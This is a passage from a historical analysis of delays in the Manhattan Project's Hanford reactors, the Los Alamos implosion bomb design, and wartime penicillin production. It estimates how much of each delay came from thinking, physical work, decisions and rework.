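The main early decision was which coolant to use. In the autumn of 1942 the Chicago laboratory planned to cool its first large reactor with helium, although a group under the physicist Eugene Wigner had proposed water. Water absorbs some neutrons, and nobody yet knew whether a reactor could lose them and still run. On 5 October Groves gave the laboratory a week to decide, arguing that even a wrong decision was better than none.

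Fermi's measurements showed that the chain reaction had more neutrons to spare than expected, which made water cooling feasible. Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated the work for DuPont, worried that the margin was still only one per cent. But he worried more about getting compressors for helium cooling in time and keeping a huge shell airtight, so in late February 1943 he chose water.

The option was open for a month or two before DuPont took it. The wait delayed little work, because the Army was still acquiring the land. DuPont had wanted an air-cooled test reactor at Oak Ridge partly because air cooling resembled helium cooling, but it broke ground there in the same month that it gave up helium. The test reactor could still supply plutonium samples and experience, though it was no longer a small version of the Hanford reactors. According to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *B Reactor*,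 there was no time to build another.

### Finding enough workers

Hanford was remote and dusty, and many workers soon left. Recruiters interviewed about 262,000 people and hired 94,307. The camp never held much more than 50,000, so the contractors hired roughly two people for every place at the peak. The Manhattan District recorded that turnover and absence seriously threatened to delay the plant. Managers added recreation halls, raised pay and lengthened the six-day week from eight hours a day to nine.

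In the summer of 1943 DuPont stopped work on the extraction plants and moved its crews to B Reactor. At the end of the year the extraction sites were still just two very large holes. Gosling attributes this to a shortage of labour and a lack of final blueprints. The lack of blueprints was a thinking delay, because DuPont had chosen the extraction process only in late May. But finished blueprints would have been of limited use without crews to follow them.

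In a January 1944 memorandum, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan Project's district office, told Groves that finishing the three reactors at two-month intervals would need 48,000 workers, and that Hanford had 31,500 (Nichols 1944). Three-month intervals would need 42,000. The estimates had risen partly because the site had missed its early labour targets and had to catch up. Nichols recommended the two-month schedule. The second reactor in fact followed the first, B, by about three and a half months, and the third came about two and a half months after the second.

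With a full workforce, Hanford might have finished B Reactor two to four months sooner. The gain for the first plutonium would have been smaller, because there was almost no fuel for the reactor in the early summer of 1944.

### Sealing the fuel

The fuel was uranium cylinders called slugs, about an inch across and five or six inches long. Water corrodes uranium, so each slug needed a watertight aluminium can. The can also had to touch the uranium all over, because a gap would trap heat and could ruin the slug inside the reactor.

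Uranium had been almost a laboratory curiosity, according to *The metal fabrication program for the Clinton Engineer Works*, DuPont's report of August 1945, so engineers had to run trials to learn whether they could extrude and machine it. Oak Ridge had already canned fuel for its test reactor, but that reactor ran much cooler. Its slugs had to meet looser standards for machining, for the soundness of the metal and for the contact between slug and can, according to the Army's volume on the plant's operations, Manhattan District (1946). Hanford began with the same methods, sending uranium to a Detroit firm to make rods and to a Toledo firm to cut them. In the spring and summer of 1944, engineers were still testing other ways of shaping the metal at a mill in Indiana.

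Raymond Grills of DuPont, one of the two men who invented the canning process that worked, described the search in a 1965 interview now in the Voices of the Manhattan Project collection. Everything else was moving ahead, he said, but "until this got done, nothing could get done." The complicated methods all failed. One evening he and a colleague, Ed Smith, decided that poor heat transfer was the problem in every one, and that they could fix it by putting the slug into its can below the surface of the coating bath.

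Physical work accounted for part of this delay, even though the answer was simple and came in an evening. A better understanding of heat transfer might have produced it months earlier, but Grills and Smith drew their conclusion from a long series of failures, and workers in the shop still had to test any proposal by making cans and checking them for leaks. Thousands of slugs then had to pass inspection, and as late as the summer of 1944 Hanford had too few to load a reactor. DuPont kept a second programme going for slugs without the bonding layer, in case the main method failed.

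The effect on the schedule was smaller than the worry suggests. B Reactor was complete in mid-August and loading began on 13 September, so it waited for fuel for four weeks at most. Crews spent some of that time on pump and instrument tests they would have needed anyway. The wait for fuel would have been longer if construction had gone faster.

### The shutdown

In the first hours of 27 September, operators ran B Reactor at a higher power than any earlier reactor had reached. After about three hours the power began to fall, and by the evening of the 28th the reactor had stopped. The next morning it started again, and its power rose to the earlier level before falling again.

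Greenewalt plotted the readings that night. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, he recalls getting a straight line on log-log paper, deciding that the cause must be radioactive decay, and going to bed. (Simple decay gives a straight line on paper with only one logarithmic scale, so he may have misremembered which kind he used.) The others had the answer by the time he got up.

The physicist John Wheeler worked out the cause from the timing of the reactor's shutdown and recovery. By his later account, he inferred that one substance was decaying into another that absorbed neutrons. On a wall chart of atomic nuclei, he found a pair with the right lifetimes, iodine and xenon. Splitting uranium produces the iodine, which turns into xenon-135 over several hours. The xenon absorbed neutrons faster than the reactor could replace them, and the chain reaction stopped. With the reactor off,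 the xenon decayed, and the reaction could begin again. Fermi confirmed the explanation by calculation and found that more fuel would overcome the effect.

The diagnosis took a day or two, and faster thinking could have saved only hours. Recovery took much longer because operators had to load more fuel and raise the power again. The reactor did not reach its full rated power until February 1945.

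### Could theory have predicted it?

Physicists could have predicted from theory that something like this might happen. They knew that splitting uranium produced dozens of new substances and that some of them would absorb neutrons. Wheeler had warned before the start-up that such products could poison the reactor, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. His wall chart listed the iodine and xenon with their lifetimes.

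He could not have learned from the chart how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons. The absorption turned out to be extraordinarily strong, and theory could not predict its strength for a particular nucleus. Physicists had to measure it with a sample of xenon-135, which lasts only hours and which only a working reactor makes in significant amounts.

The test reactor at Oak Ridge had been making it since November 1943, but too little to attract attention. Xenon disappears in two ways, by decaying and by absorbing neutrons. In a weak reactor nearly all of it decays before a neutron reaches it. When a reactor has run steadily for a few days, the share of neutrons lost to xenon is roughly

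share lost = *m* × *φ* / (*φ* + *φ*₀).

Here *φ* is the intensity of neutrons in the reactor, *m* is the largest share that xenon can take, and *φ*₀ is the intensity at which as much xenon disappears by absorption as by decay. At a hundredth of *φ*₀ the loss is about one per cent of *m*. At *φ*₀ it is half of *m*. The Oak Ridge reactor was built for about one megawatt and B Reactor for 250. Intensity does not rise in exact proportion to power, because B Reactor also held more uranium, but the difference in intensity was still very large. Pitt writes that the physicists had not seen xenon as a problem in the earlier reactor.

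A physicist who suspected xenon could have looked for it in the test reactor at Oak Ridge by holding the power steady for two or three days, watching for a slow drift in the controls, then shutting down and watching the drift reverse. The effect would have been small, but a small effect with the right timing would have been enough to calculate *φ*₀. The test reactor started three months before crews began building B Reactor, so the warning could have arrived in time to influence the design. Better thinking and a few days' testing could therefore have let the designers allow for xenon in advance.

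Even so, the time saved would have been limited. Forewarned operators would have needed to load the extra fuel from the start, and Hanford was short of fuel in September 1944. The first extraction plant was not finished until December, so used fuel removed much before late autumn would have had to wait for processing.

### The spare channels

The repair was possible because B Reactor had 2,004 fuel channels, while the physicists' design had called for 1,500. Operators only had to fill more of the existing channels.

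Much of the usual story, that cautious engineers overruled confident physicists, is true. Pitt credits George Graves of DuPont, who kept the additional channels even though the physicists and the Army complained that he was too cautious. But according to a letter by a colleague of Wigner's in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, Wigner's group planned fewer channels because uranium was scarce. When they began work in the spring of 1942, they had to design for 200 tons, which meant 1,500 channels. Much more uranium was available by the time DuPont took over. The letter also reports a witness's claim that Fermi was the first to suggest 2,004 channels, though it also attributes the decision to Graves.

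DuPont added a third more channels to cover errors it could not identify, not because of xenon. A DuPont physicist who worked with Graves recalled, in an account published by the Nuclear Museum, that the two of them thought the smaller reactor would probably fail to reach its design power. They told DuPont's manufacturing director this when the shield blocks, through which workers would insert the fuel, were just ready to ship. He accepted the change, and the physicist called the lost time acceptable. The extra channels worked because the most likely errors could all be corrected by adding uranium.

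Without the spare channels, Hanford would have needed a new reactor. Radiation made many parts of a reactor impossible to reach once it had run at power, so nobody could have drilled more channels through B Reactor. A replacement would have taken about a year to deliver plutonium. Building B from its base took six and a half months, start-up came six weeks later, and the first delivery came a little over four months after that. A replacement begun in October 1944 would have made its first delivery in about October 1945, eight months late and after Japan's surrender. New shield blocks might have added a month or two.

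DuPont would have had other choices. It could have changed the third reactor, which was still under construction, and this might have saved a few months. It could also have run the reactors at low power, where xenon absorbs fewer neutrons, and produced plutonium slowly. The delay would plausibly have been three to ten months. The lower figures depend on how much power a 1,500-channel reactor could have sustained.

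### The reactors' rate of output

The amount of plutonium a reactor makes depends on its power and on how long it runs. Once the Hanford reactors were running, further design work could shorten the wait for a given quantity only by finding a safe way to raise the power, and the flow of cooling water limited how high the power could go.

A chart attached to Nichols's memorandum appears to show the first finished units of plutonium as due in the thirteenth month after the first reactor's completion, which would have been September 1945. The programme beat that schedule. OSTI states that by August 1945 the three reactors had made enough plutonium for the test device and two bombs. This may be partly because the implosion design developed at Los Alamos needed less plutonium than the design it replaced.

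About seven months passed between the start-up of B Reactor and the arrival of plutonium in quantity. Xenon caused up to two months of this delay, and the other five to seven were spent running the reactors, storing the fuel and extracting the plutonium.

### The delays in months

The table below uses the same method as the Oak Ridge table, but for producing plutonium in quantity instead of uranium for the first bomb.

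| Delay | Category | Time lost at the plant (months) | Time lost to plutonium in quantity (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the coolant | Decision | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| Unfinished blueprints for the extraction plants | Thinking | 1–3 | 0–1 |
| Too few construction workers | Physical | 2–4 | 0–2 |
| Working out how to seal the fuel | Thinking | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 |
| Testing and making the sealed fuel | Physical | 0–1 | 0–1 |
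| Finding the cause of the shutdown | Thinking | 0–0.25 | 0–0.25 |
| Adding fuel and regaining power | Rework | 1–3 | 0–2 |
| Running the reactors and extracting the plutonium | Physical | 5–7 | 5–7 |

The last column contains 5 to 10 months of physical delay, up to two months of rework, just under two of thinking and up to one of decision-making. The high figures overlap because both fuel rows include the same four weeks before loading, and the last two rows include the same seven months after start-up. With these shared periods counted only once, the total delay is between 7 and 12 months.

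Plutonium arrived in quantity about 28 months after Roosevelt's approval. Liberty ships took 15 to 18 months to reach volume, so the novelty penalty was 10 to 13 months. Novelty did not cause all of that delay, since a familiar factory in the same desert would also have struggled to keep its workers. The wait for the reactors to make plutonium was by far the largest part of the penalty. The scientists could have shortened that wait mainly by starting the reactors earlier, which depended on builders and fuel.

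## The implosion bomb at Los Alamos, 1944 to 1945

Plutonium began to reach Los Alamos in quantity in May 1945, and on 16 July the laboratory set off a test device made from it in the New Mexico desert. Designing that device took more new thinking than anything at Oak Ridge or Hanford. The laboratory's original method failed in the summer of 1944, and the staff had about a year to make a much harder one work. If faster thinking could have saved much time anywhere in the atomic programme, it should have been at Los Alamos.

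### Why the gun design failed

An atomic bomb has to bring together enough uranium or plutonium for a runaway chain reaction, very quickly. The simplest method is to fire one piece into another from a gun. When Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, its scientists expected to use a gun for either material.

A gun-type bomb has to bring its two pieces together quickly, because a stray neutron can start the chain reaction before they meet. The heat then drives them apart and most of the material goes to waste. Reactor plutonium releases many stray neutrons because some of it absorbs an extra neutron in the fuel and becomes plutonium-240, a heavier isotope whose atoms sometimes split on their own. According to the Manhattan District's history of Los Alamos, the planned gun was already near the upper limit of standard gun design, so the engineers could not simply make it faster. Removing the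 plutonium-240 would have meant building another enrichment plant.

Nobody could measure the problem until a reactor had made some plutonium. Earlier samples came from particle accelerators, which produced tiny amounts that had absorbed too few neutrons to contain much plutonium-240. The laboratory's first physics experiment, in July 1943, used an almost invisible speck of plutonium. The test reactor at Oak Ridge supplied larger samples early in 1944. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), experiments by the physicist Emilio Segrè began to cast doubt on the plutonium gun that spring, and further results confirmed the problem in July.

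Physicists could have suspected earlier, from theory, that reactor-made plutonium would split on its own too often for a gun-type bomb. They knew that some heavy atoms split on their own, and that a nucleus can absorb a neutron without splitting, which is how plutonium-240 forms. But they could not reliably calculate how often plutonium-240 would split, and the gun would still have worked if the rate was low enough. As with xenon at Hanford, they needed a sample that only a reactor could make, so most of this wait was physical delay.

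### From the gun to implosion

An implosion bomb squeezes its plutonium so quickly that stray neutrons have much less time to start the chain reaction too early. Physicists had discussed the idea at Berkeley in the summer of 1942, and Seth Neddermeyer ran a small set of experiments on it during the laboratory's first year. In September 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann, an expert on shock waves, visited and argued that implosion might need less material than the gun design. The laboratory's Governing Board decided on 28 October to strengthen the implosion work.

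According to the Manhattan District's history, the real priority of implosion rose only slowly after that meeting. The engineers were organised around the gun and "could not be redirected overnight". Implosion had equal priority with the gun by the end of 1943, but it became the laboratory's main task only after the plutonium gun failed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 October 1943 | The Governing Board decides to strengthen the implosion work |
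| 4 April 1944 | Punched-card calculating machines arrive |
| 20 July 1944 | Oppenheimer gives implosion all possible priority |
| 14 August 1944 | Two new divisions, for weapon physics and explosives, formally begin |
| September 1944 | Robert Christy proposes the design that the laboratory later builds |
| March 1945 | The laboratory approves the design and plans a test for 4 July |
| 7 May 1945 | Rehearsal with about 100 tons of ordinary explosive |
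| 30 June 1945 | Division leaders move the test from 13 to 16 July |
| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test |

The nine months between the Board's decision and Oppenheimer's order were partly a delay in deciding, because the laboratory could have committed fully to implosion but had only partly done so. This caution was reasonable at the time, since the gun looked much more certain and nobody had yet made a measurement that counted against it.

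The work on the plutonium gun also helped the uranium bomb. By August 1944 the engineers had thoroughly proved a gun with a higher muzzle velocity than the uranium bomb needed, so they could finish the uranium gun without meeting any new basic difficulty while most of the laboratory moved to implosion.

### The hand computers

At the time a "computer" was a person who did calculations. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes a group of computers that began in the spring of 1943 with about a dozen volunteers, many of them married to scientists. It grew to 25 people, about half from the Women's Army Corps. Five or six at a time worked four-hour shifts on mechanical desk calculators.

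Mary Frankel, the group's first supervisor, divided each problem into simple steps and wrote them on a form so that several people could work on different parts at once. They ran the more important calculations twice to catch errors. Most problems took from part of a day to a few days. Dust from the unpaved road wore out the calculators, and sending them away for repair held up the work until two physicists, Richard Feynman and Nicholas Metropolis, began repairing them in their office.

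By the autumn of 1943 the group was struggling with calculations for the gun. The pieces of material formed awkward shapes as they came together, and working out how neutrons would move through them took far more arithmetic than it would for a simple sphere. Dana Mitchell, who ran the laboratory's purchasing, had seen astronomers at Columbia University use IBM accounting machines that read numbers from punched cards. *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First*, a thesis chapter on the laboratory's early weapons work, gives his estimate that one gun calculation would take six to eight months by hand and three to four weeks by machine.

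The laboratory ordered the machines that autumn but did not receive them until April 1944. By then the managers had decided to use them for implosion instead.

### The punched-card machines

The equations for an implosion describe how a shock wave moves through material that changes as the wave passes. No formula solves them, so the staff calculated the motion in small steps of time. A deck of cards recorded the state of the material at one instant, with one card for each point. Operators passed the deck through about a dozen machine operations to get the state a moment later, then started again. Where the wave crossed from one material to another, the arithmetic was too complicated for the machines, so people did it by hand until the wave had crossed.

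The staff saved time by preparing before the machines came. Naomi Livesay, a mathematician and the only person at the laboratory with formal training on the equipment, worked out the procedure with Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson in February and March. The people who calculated by hand then rehearsed it, each doing a single operation and passing the result along on an index card. Together they matched the speed expected of the machines.

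In April Feynman held a race between the people and the machines. They were nearly level for two days, until the people tired. The machines could run in three shifts, six days a week.

Sources disagree about how long the first implosion calculation took. Lewis and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Computing on the mesa* (2020) both say three months. But Archer's *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (2021) says it began within a week of the delivery on 4 April and ended in May, which is eight weeks at most. The longer figure may include the preparation in March.

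Later calculations took about three weeks or slightly less. IBM supplied faster multiplying machines, which the laboratory began using in November 1944, but much of the gain in speed came from better organisation. The Army had not told the soldiers who operated the machines what the work was for. Feynman got Oppenheimer's permission to tell them, and they soon found better ways of working. One was to print the cards for different problems in different colours, so that two or three problems could move through the machines at once and fewer machines stood idle.

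The date of this improvement determines whether the faster calculations came in time to influence the design. Lewis describes it among the events of 1944. Archer thinks Feynman's talk with the operators probably came in April 1945, after a month in which they had finished no calculations. The group's output fits Archer's date better, because it finished eight problems by the end of 1944, or roughly one a month, and then twelve between April and July 1945.

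Twelve problems in four months is one every ten days. Two or three were in progress at once, so each spent about three to four weeks in the machine room, close to the three weeks usually quoted. Much of the improvement was therefore in the number of problems finished per month rather than in the time each one took.

If Archer is right, the laboratory approved its design in March 1945 using mostly slow calculations. Lewis counts 17 problems finished in 1945, 12 of them between April and July, so at most five came before the approval, in addition to the eight from 1944. At the later rate of three a month, the group could have finished those eight to thirteen problems in three to four months instead of about eleven. The operators could have used coloured cards from the start, so this was a delay in thinking, although secrecy caused part of it.

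The machines also had physical limits. Dust made their switches stick, which caused errors. Nelson asked IBM for faster multipliers in June 1944, and they were first used about five months later. The electronic computer ENIAC could do in 30 seconds a calculation that took a person 20 hours, but its builders did not finish it until the end of 1945.

### What calculation replaced

Calculation was valuable because the laboratory had very little plutonium until the spring of 1945, and a full trial would have destroyed whatever it used. The Department of Energy's *Computers* says that theoretical calculations were the only way to test central elements of the designs before Trinity. *Manhattan Project Nuclear Science & Technology Developments at Los Alamos* (Chadwick, 2021) reports that the physicists had too little time or material to measure some basic quantities directly, so they measured something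 easier and calculated the rest.

The calculations also changed the design. They helped to rule out the version that the laboratory had pursued until late 1944, because small irregularities might have stopped it from working. Christy's version was less sensitive to such irregularities. According to *The Fission Bomb Had to Come First*, the engineers built it because it was the only version that the theorists had simulated in detail. With more calculating capacity, the laboratory might have had several well-understood designs to choose from.

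But the early theory assumed a perfectly even squeeze, which real explosives did not produce. Photographs of the first small trials showed serious irregularities, and for a time some of the staff wondered whether these were optical illusions. Calculations of a perfect implosion could not settle the question. Between late 1944 and the spring of 1945, the laboratory carried out hundreds of experiments and developed several separate ways of observing the very brief implosion.

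Much of the other work was ordinary manufacturing, made difficult by the precision it needed. Engineers struggled to make reliable detonators and to cast explosives accurately. In July 1945 the laboratory still had too few good castings for both the Trinity test and a full-scale trial without plutonium scheduled two days before it. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives division, spent most of a night repairing flawed castings.

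The metalworkers could learn little about plutonium until they had some to work with. Chadwick notes that a step now considered basic to working the metal was first suggested only a few months before the Trinity test. In April 1945 physicists finally had enough plutonium for a first experiment in sustaining a chain reaction with it.

### Why the laboratory tested only one bomb

The United States used the uranium bomb in war without a full test. Gosling says its designers were confident enough to think a test unnecessary. Carr adds that they had rigorously tested every component at Los Alamos. The staff could separately check the firing of the gun, the measurements of the uranium and the combination of the two, all without a nuclear explosion. A full test would also have used up uranium that Oak Ridge could not quickly replace.

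The plutonium bomb had no such set of separate checks. All its parts had to work together within a tiny fraction of a second, and no trial without plutonium could show whether they would. Carr quotes two reasons that Kenneth Bainbridge, the Harvard physicist who directed the test, later gave for holding it. He said that the step from small experiments and theory to a working weapon was enormous, and that a bomb that failed over enemy territory would have lost its surprise and might have given the enemy a large amount of plutonium.

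The results support Bainbridge's caution about theory. According to Gosling, the theorists expected an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of TNT in the autumn of 1944, and by April 1945 they hoped for about 5,000. Chadwick gives the latest estimate for the Trinity test as 24,800 tons, about five times the April figure. Lewis writes that Trinity verified the calculations. The calculations were right that the design would work, but they greatly underestimated the size of the explosion.

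Trinity also took a lot of time and plutonium. It needed roads, bunkers, towers and hundreds of miles of cable. One construction crew of 200 worked for 30 days without a break, rested briefly and did the same twice more. The rehearsal in May helped the staff prepare their instruments, although a stray electrical signal set it off a quarter of a second early and some of the data were lost. Most of these preparations overlapped with the design work, so they probably added little to the schedule.

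The test had to come before the decision to use the bomb. The second plutonium device exploded over Nagasaki on 9 August, 24 days after the test of the first. If the laboratory had trusted its theory enough to skip the test, it might have had a plutonium bomb ready up to 24 days earlier. But better theory alone might not have persuaded anyone to take that risk.

### Would a finished design have brought the test forward?

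Even if the laboratory had had a complete and correct design in January 1945, it would have had to wait for enough plutonium to build one device. The first plutonium from Hanford arrived only on 2 February.

By August the reactors had made enough for the test device and two bombs. If all of it had reached Los Alamos by the middle of that month, a rough calculation gives the date when the first third arrived. If deliveries rose steadily from nothing, as the estimate for Y-12 assumed of its output, the first third arrived after

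√(1/3) ≈ 0.58

of the delivery period. Counting from early February, that is late May. Counting from the beginning of May, when deliveries became substantial, it is about 1 July. Chemists and metalworkers then needed time to purify and shape the metal. Allowing two to three weeks for that and for final assembly, the earliest possible test falls between the middle of June and the middle of July.

A finished design in January would therefore have brought the test forward by a month at most, and possibly not at all. This estimate is rough, because the dates and sizes of individual shipments could change it by several weeks.

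The people involved also planned around when the plutonium would arrive. According to the Manhattan District's history, the bomb had to be ready by the time usable quantities of material were available. Ed Hammel recalls in *The Taming of “49”* (Los Alamos Science, 2000) that many of the staff knew when the production plants were likely to start and how much plutonium to expect from them. The Nuclear Museum says that from early 1945 Groves could see roughly when he would have enough for a test and for a bomb. As with the uranium bomb, the design work might have gone faster if the material had been due sooner.

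By the last weeks, however, the laboratory's own work was setting the date. In March the test was planned for 4 July. In June the date was 13 July, according to Bainbridge's *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test*. On 30 June every division leader reported the earliest day his work could be ready, which made 16 July the earliest possible date for the test. President Truman also wanted the result for his meeting with Stalin at Potsdam, so the organisers did not wait for the better weather forecast for 18 and 19 July. The twelve-day delay suggests that the device and the plutonium were ready at nearly the same time.

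A better design might still have saved time by needing less plutonium. A device that needed half as much could have been ready for a test several weeks earlier. But a more ambitious design would have needed more trial firings before anyone trusted it, and the laboratory had just given up a design that looked risky. The estimates leave out this possible saving because it is too uncertain.

### The delays in months

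The table uses the same method as the earlier ones, with the Trinity test as the finishing date.

| Delay | Category | Time lost at the laboratory (months) | Time lost to the Trinity test (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring reactor-made plutonium | Physical | 2–4 | 0–1 |
| Moving staff to implosion after October 1943 | Decision | 2–9 | 0–1 |
| Calculating and choosing a design | Thinking | 2–5 | 0–1 |
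| Trial firings and making the parts | Physical | 6–9 | 0–1 |
| Repairing flawed castings | Rework | 0–0.5 | 0–0.5 |

The figures in the last column do not add up, because the arrival of plutonium limits all of them to the same month.

The estimate for calculation and design covers the eleven months from the reorganisation in August 1944 to the test. The laboratory kept its first design until late 1944. Instant calculation might have shown that design's weakness in September, when Christy made his proposal, which would have saved two or three months. Instant results from the detailed simulations that preceded the approval in March might have saved another one or two. The low figure allows for the concurrent trial firings, which might have delayed the choice of design even if calculation had been instant.

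Instant thinking could therefore have removed two to five of those eleven months (18 to 45 per cent) if plutonium had been plentiful. By Amdahl's law, that would have made the work 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast. With the plutonium that actually arrived, instant thinking would have saved at most one month (9 per cent).

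## Mass-producing penicillin, 1941 to 1945

The people who set out to mass-produce penicillin had to wait for a mould to grow, much as the designers at Los Alamos had to wait for reactors to make plutonium. Certain moulds of the genus *Penicillium* produce the drug, which kills many of the bacteria that infect wounds. The bacteriologist Alexander Fleming discovered it in London in 1928. From 1939 a team at Oxford led by Howard Florey learned to extract it and showed that it protected mice from a deadly infection.

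In February 1941 the Oxford team gave penicillin to a policeman who had a severe infection from a scratch. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, he recovered remarkably within days, but the supply ran out and he died. The team grew the mould on the surface of a broth in shallow vessels, which workers had to fill, seed and empty by hand. Each batch took about ten days. According to Costello's *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry* (1966), it took about 210 litres of broth to make a million units of penicillin. (A unit measures the drug's power to stop bacteria.) In the Australian army trials described in Short's *Antibacterial Warfare* (2021), doctors gave 200,000 units a day, so 210 litres of broth would have treated one patient for five days.

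British industry was too busy with other war work to attempt large-scale production, so Florey and the biochemist Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States. They reached the Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, on 14 July 1941, and work began the next day, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics*.

### Output by year

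American output stayed tiny for two years and then rose very quickly.

| Year | Billions of units | Pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Too little to treat one patient | – |
| 1942 | Enough for about 100 patients at most | – |
| 1943 | 21 | 29 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 3,200 |
| 1945 | More than 6,800 | 14,000 |

The unit figures come from the American Chemical Society. The weights and the first two rows come from *Certification of Antibiotics* by Welch, who ran the government's testing of the drug. HistoryNet's figures of 1,633 billion units for 1944 and 7,052 billion for 1945 would not change the argument. Short puts output at nine billion units a week in October 1943, but that figure is probably monthly, because three weeks at that rate would have exceeded the total for the whole year.

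In May 1944 American plants made 100 billion units, 250 times as much as a year earlier, according to Time's *Penicillin Production*. At the Australian dose, that was enough for half a million days of treatment, compared with 2,000 in May 1943. One of the government's main aims was to have enough penicillin for the invasion of Normandy in June 1944, so May 1944 is a reasonable date for useful output. That was 34 months after the Oxford team reached Peoria. Subtracting the Liberty ship's 15 to 18 months leaves a novelty penalty of 16 to 19 months.

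The penalty depends heavily on how much penicillin counts as enough. Welch writes that the supply met the early demands of the armed forces by September 1943. Using that lower standard would cut the penalty to between 8 and 11 months.

### A better broth

The Peoria laboratory specialised in fermentation, growing microbes in vats to make useful chemicals. Andrew Moyer, its expert on feeding moulds, replaced the sugar in the Oxford broth with lactose, the sugar in milk. He also added corn-steep liquor, a thick by-product of making cornstarch. The liquor raised the yield about tenfold. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service, the lactose doubled it again, so the two changes made each litre of broth about twenty times as productive.

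Nobody had predicted that corn-steep liquor would work so well. The laboratory, in the middle of the corn belt, had been looking for a use for it and tried it in almost all its fermentation work. *The Discovery of Penicillin* adds that Moyer suggested it when an ingredient of Heatley's broth was unavailable. The discovery was therefore largely luck, though the laboratory's habit of trying the liquor helped.

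The experiments with additives were also quick, lasting about a month before the staff turned to finding other moulds (Hektoen International, 2024). That was enough time for only three successive ten-day batches, although the staff could try many different broths in each. Better reasoning might have saved a few weeks.

The laboratory later added phenylacetic acid, which the mould builds into its penicillin. This step depended more on reasoning, because chemists needed some idea of what the molecule contained before they could choose a piece to supply.

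### Better moulds

The Oxford mould grew well on the surface of a broth but made only traces of penicillin when submerged. Kenneth Raper's group at Peoria grew other strains of *Penicillium* and measured the yield of each until it found one that produced an acceptable amount when submerged.

Good strains were rare. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that only one other mould in a Department of Agriculture collection of 1,000 made penicillin. When Raper and two colleagues later tested moulds from food, spoiled produce and soil, nearly all their *Penicillium* strains made a detectable amount, but very few came close to the best. The two counts may differ simply because one test could detect smaller amounts of penicillin than the other. According to *Structural Variation among Wild and Industrial Strains of Penicillium chrysogenum*, the new strains fell into two groups, high producers and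 low producers.

The search spread around the world, and Army pilots brought back soil samples. The best mould came from a rotten cantaloupe in a Peoria market, and it made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. The laboratory's staff were lucky to find it so close by, but they recognised its value only because they were already measuring hundreds of other moulds.

Researchers at the Carnegie Institution then exposed the cantaloupe strain to X-rays, which change genes at random, and kept a mutant that produced more penicillin. A group at the University of Wisconsin improved that mutant with ultraviolet light. Biologists had known since the 1920s that X-rays cause mutations, so a well-read planner might have started this work in 1941 on whatever strain was available. But nobody knew which genes controlled penicillin production, so the planner would still have had to grow the mutants to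 find the best one.

### Growing the mould in deep tanks

Robert Coghill, the head of fermentation at Peoria, suggested at his first meeting with Florey that the mould could be grown throughout a tank of stirred broth, with air bubbling through it. The idea came from reasoning by analogy. According to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*, manufacturers already grew other moulds in large vats to make organic acids. Pfizer, a Brooklyn chemical company, had made citric acid with a mould since 1919, and its chemist Jasper Kane had helped work out how to do so in deep tanks.

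Deep tanks mainly let a few workers manage more broth. According to MIT Technology Review, surface production needed thousands of flasks or milk bottles a day. One 10,000-gallon tank holds about as much as 38,000 one-litre flasks.

The idea was available on the first day, but making it work took much longer. Air made the corn-steep broth foam badly until the drug company Squibb found a chemical that stopped the foaming. The tanks needed new cooling and stirring equipment. Penicillin also breaks down easily, and manufacturers lost up to two-thirds of it during purification. They eventually got the best results by freeze-drying it.

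| Gain | How people found it | One test round | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn-steep liquor | Habit and luck | About ten days in shallow vessels | Ten times the yield |
| Milk sugar | Trial by an expert on mould nutrition | About ten days in shallow vessels | Twice the yield |
| Cantaloupe mould | Screening and luck | About ten days in shallow vessels, less in tanks | Six times the yield of Fleming's mould |
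| X-ray and ultraviolet mutants | Screening of random changes | One batch or more for each generation | A further rise |
| Deep tanks | Reasoning from other products | One batch, or months for a new plant | Thousands of times more broth per vessel |

The first three gains multiply to about 120. Costello's figures give a larger total of 420, because the broth needed for a million units fell from 210 litres to half a litre by 1945. Mutants, added chemicals and better control of the tanks might account for the remaining factor of three or four. But half a litre seems too low for ordinary production. Pfizer's first deep-tank plant held about 400,000 litres, and at that yield nine fillings would have matched the whole American output of 1945. Costello's figure probably describes the best broths, before any losses in purification.

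### The limits set by a growing mould

However hard researchers thought, they had to wait for the mould to grow. At ten days a batch, they could have run about 100 successive rounds in the 34 months before May 1944. The real limit was lower because they also had to prepare each batch and measure the result. The measurement depended on growth too. In Heatley's standard test, researchers placed a sample on a plate of bacteria and measured how far around it the bacteria failed to grow.

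Batches became shorter as the strains and tanks improved, but Costello gives no figures. Halving the length of a batch would have doubled the possible number of rounds, which helps to explain why progress sped up.

The limit affected some searches more than others. A laboratory with enough flasks and staff can test 1,000 wild moulds in a single round, and more workers would have shortened that search almost as much as better workers. Improving a mould by mutation takes longer. Each generation starts from the best survivor of the one before, so ten generations need at least ten rounds, however many flasks there are.

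The move to larger vessels also happened one step at a time. A broth that worked in a flask might foam, overheat or pick up stray microbes in a tank, and operators learned this only by filling one. John Smith, a manager at Pfizer, complained that the mould was "as temperamental as an opera singer" and that losing a 2,000-gallon tank cost far more than losing a flask.

Clinical trials took time because patients had to fall ill and then recover. Early in 1943 Army doctors began treating soldiers with infected bones at a hospital in Utah, and the results persuaded the Army that the drug was vital. The doctors could not have run such trials much earlier because there was too little penicillin. Companies hesitated to invest in production partly because few patients had received the drug.

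### Building the plants

The government's Committee on Medical Research brought the drug companies together in October 1941 and again in December, ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. At the second meeting Coghill reported the results with corn-steep liquor. George Merck, the head of the drug company Merck, said that industry would produce the kilogram Florey wanted if his company's laboratories could confirm Coghill's results. According to Costello, the companies also received copies of the patent application for growing the mould in deep tanks.

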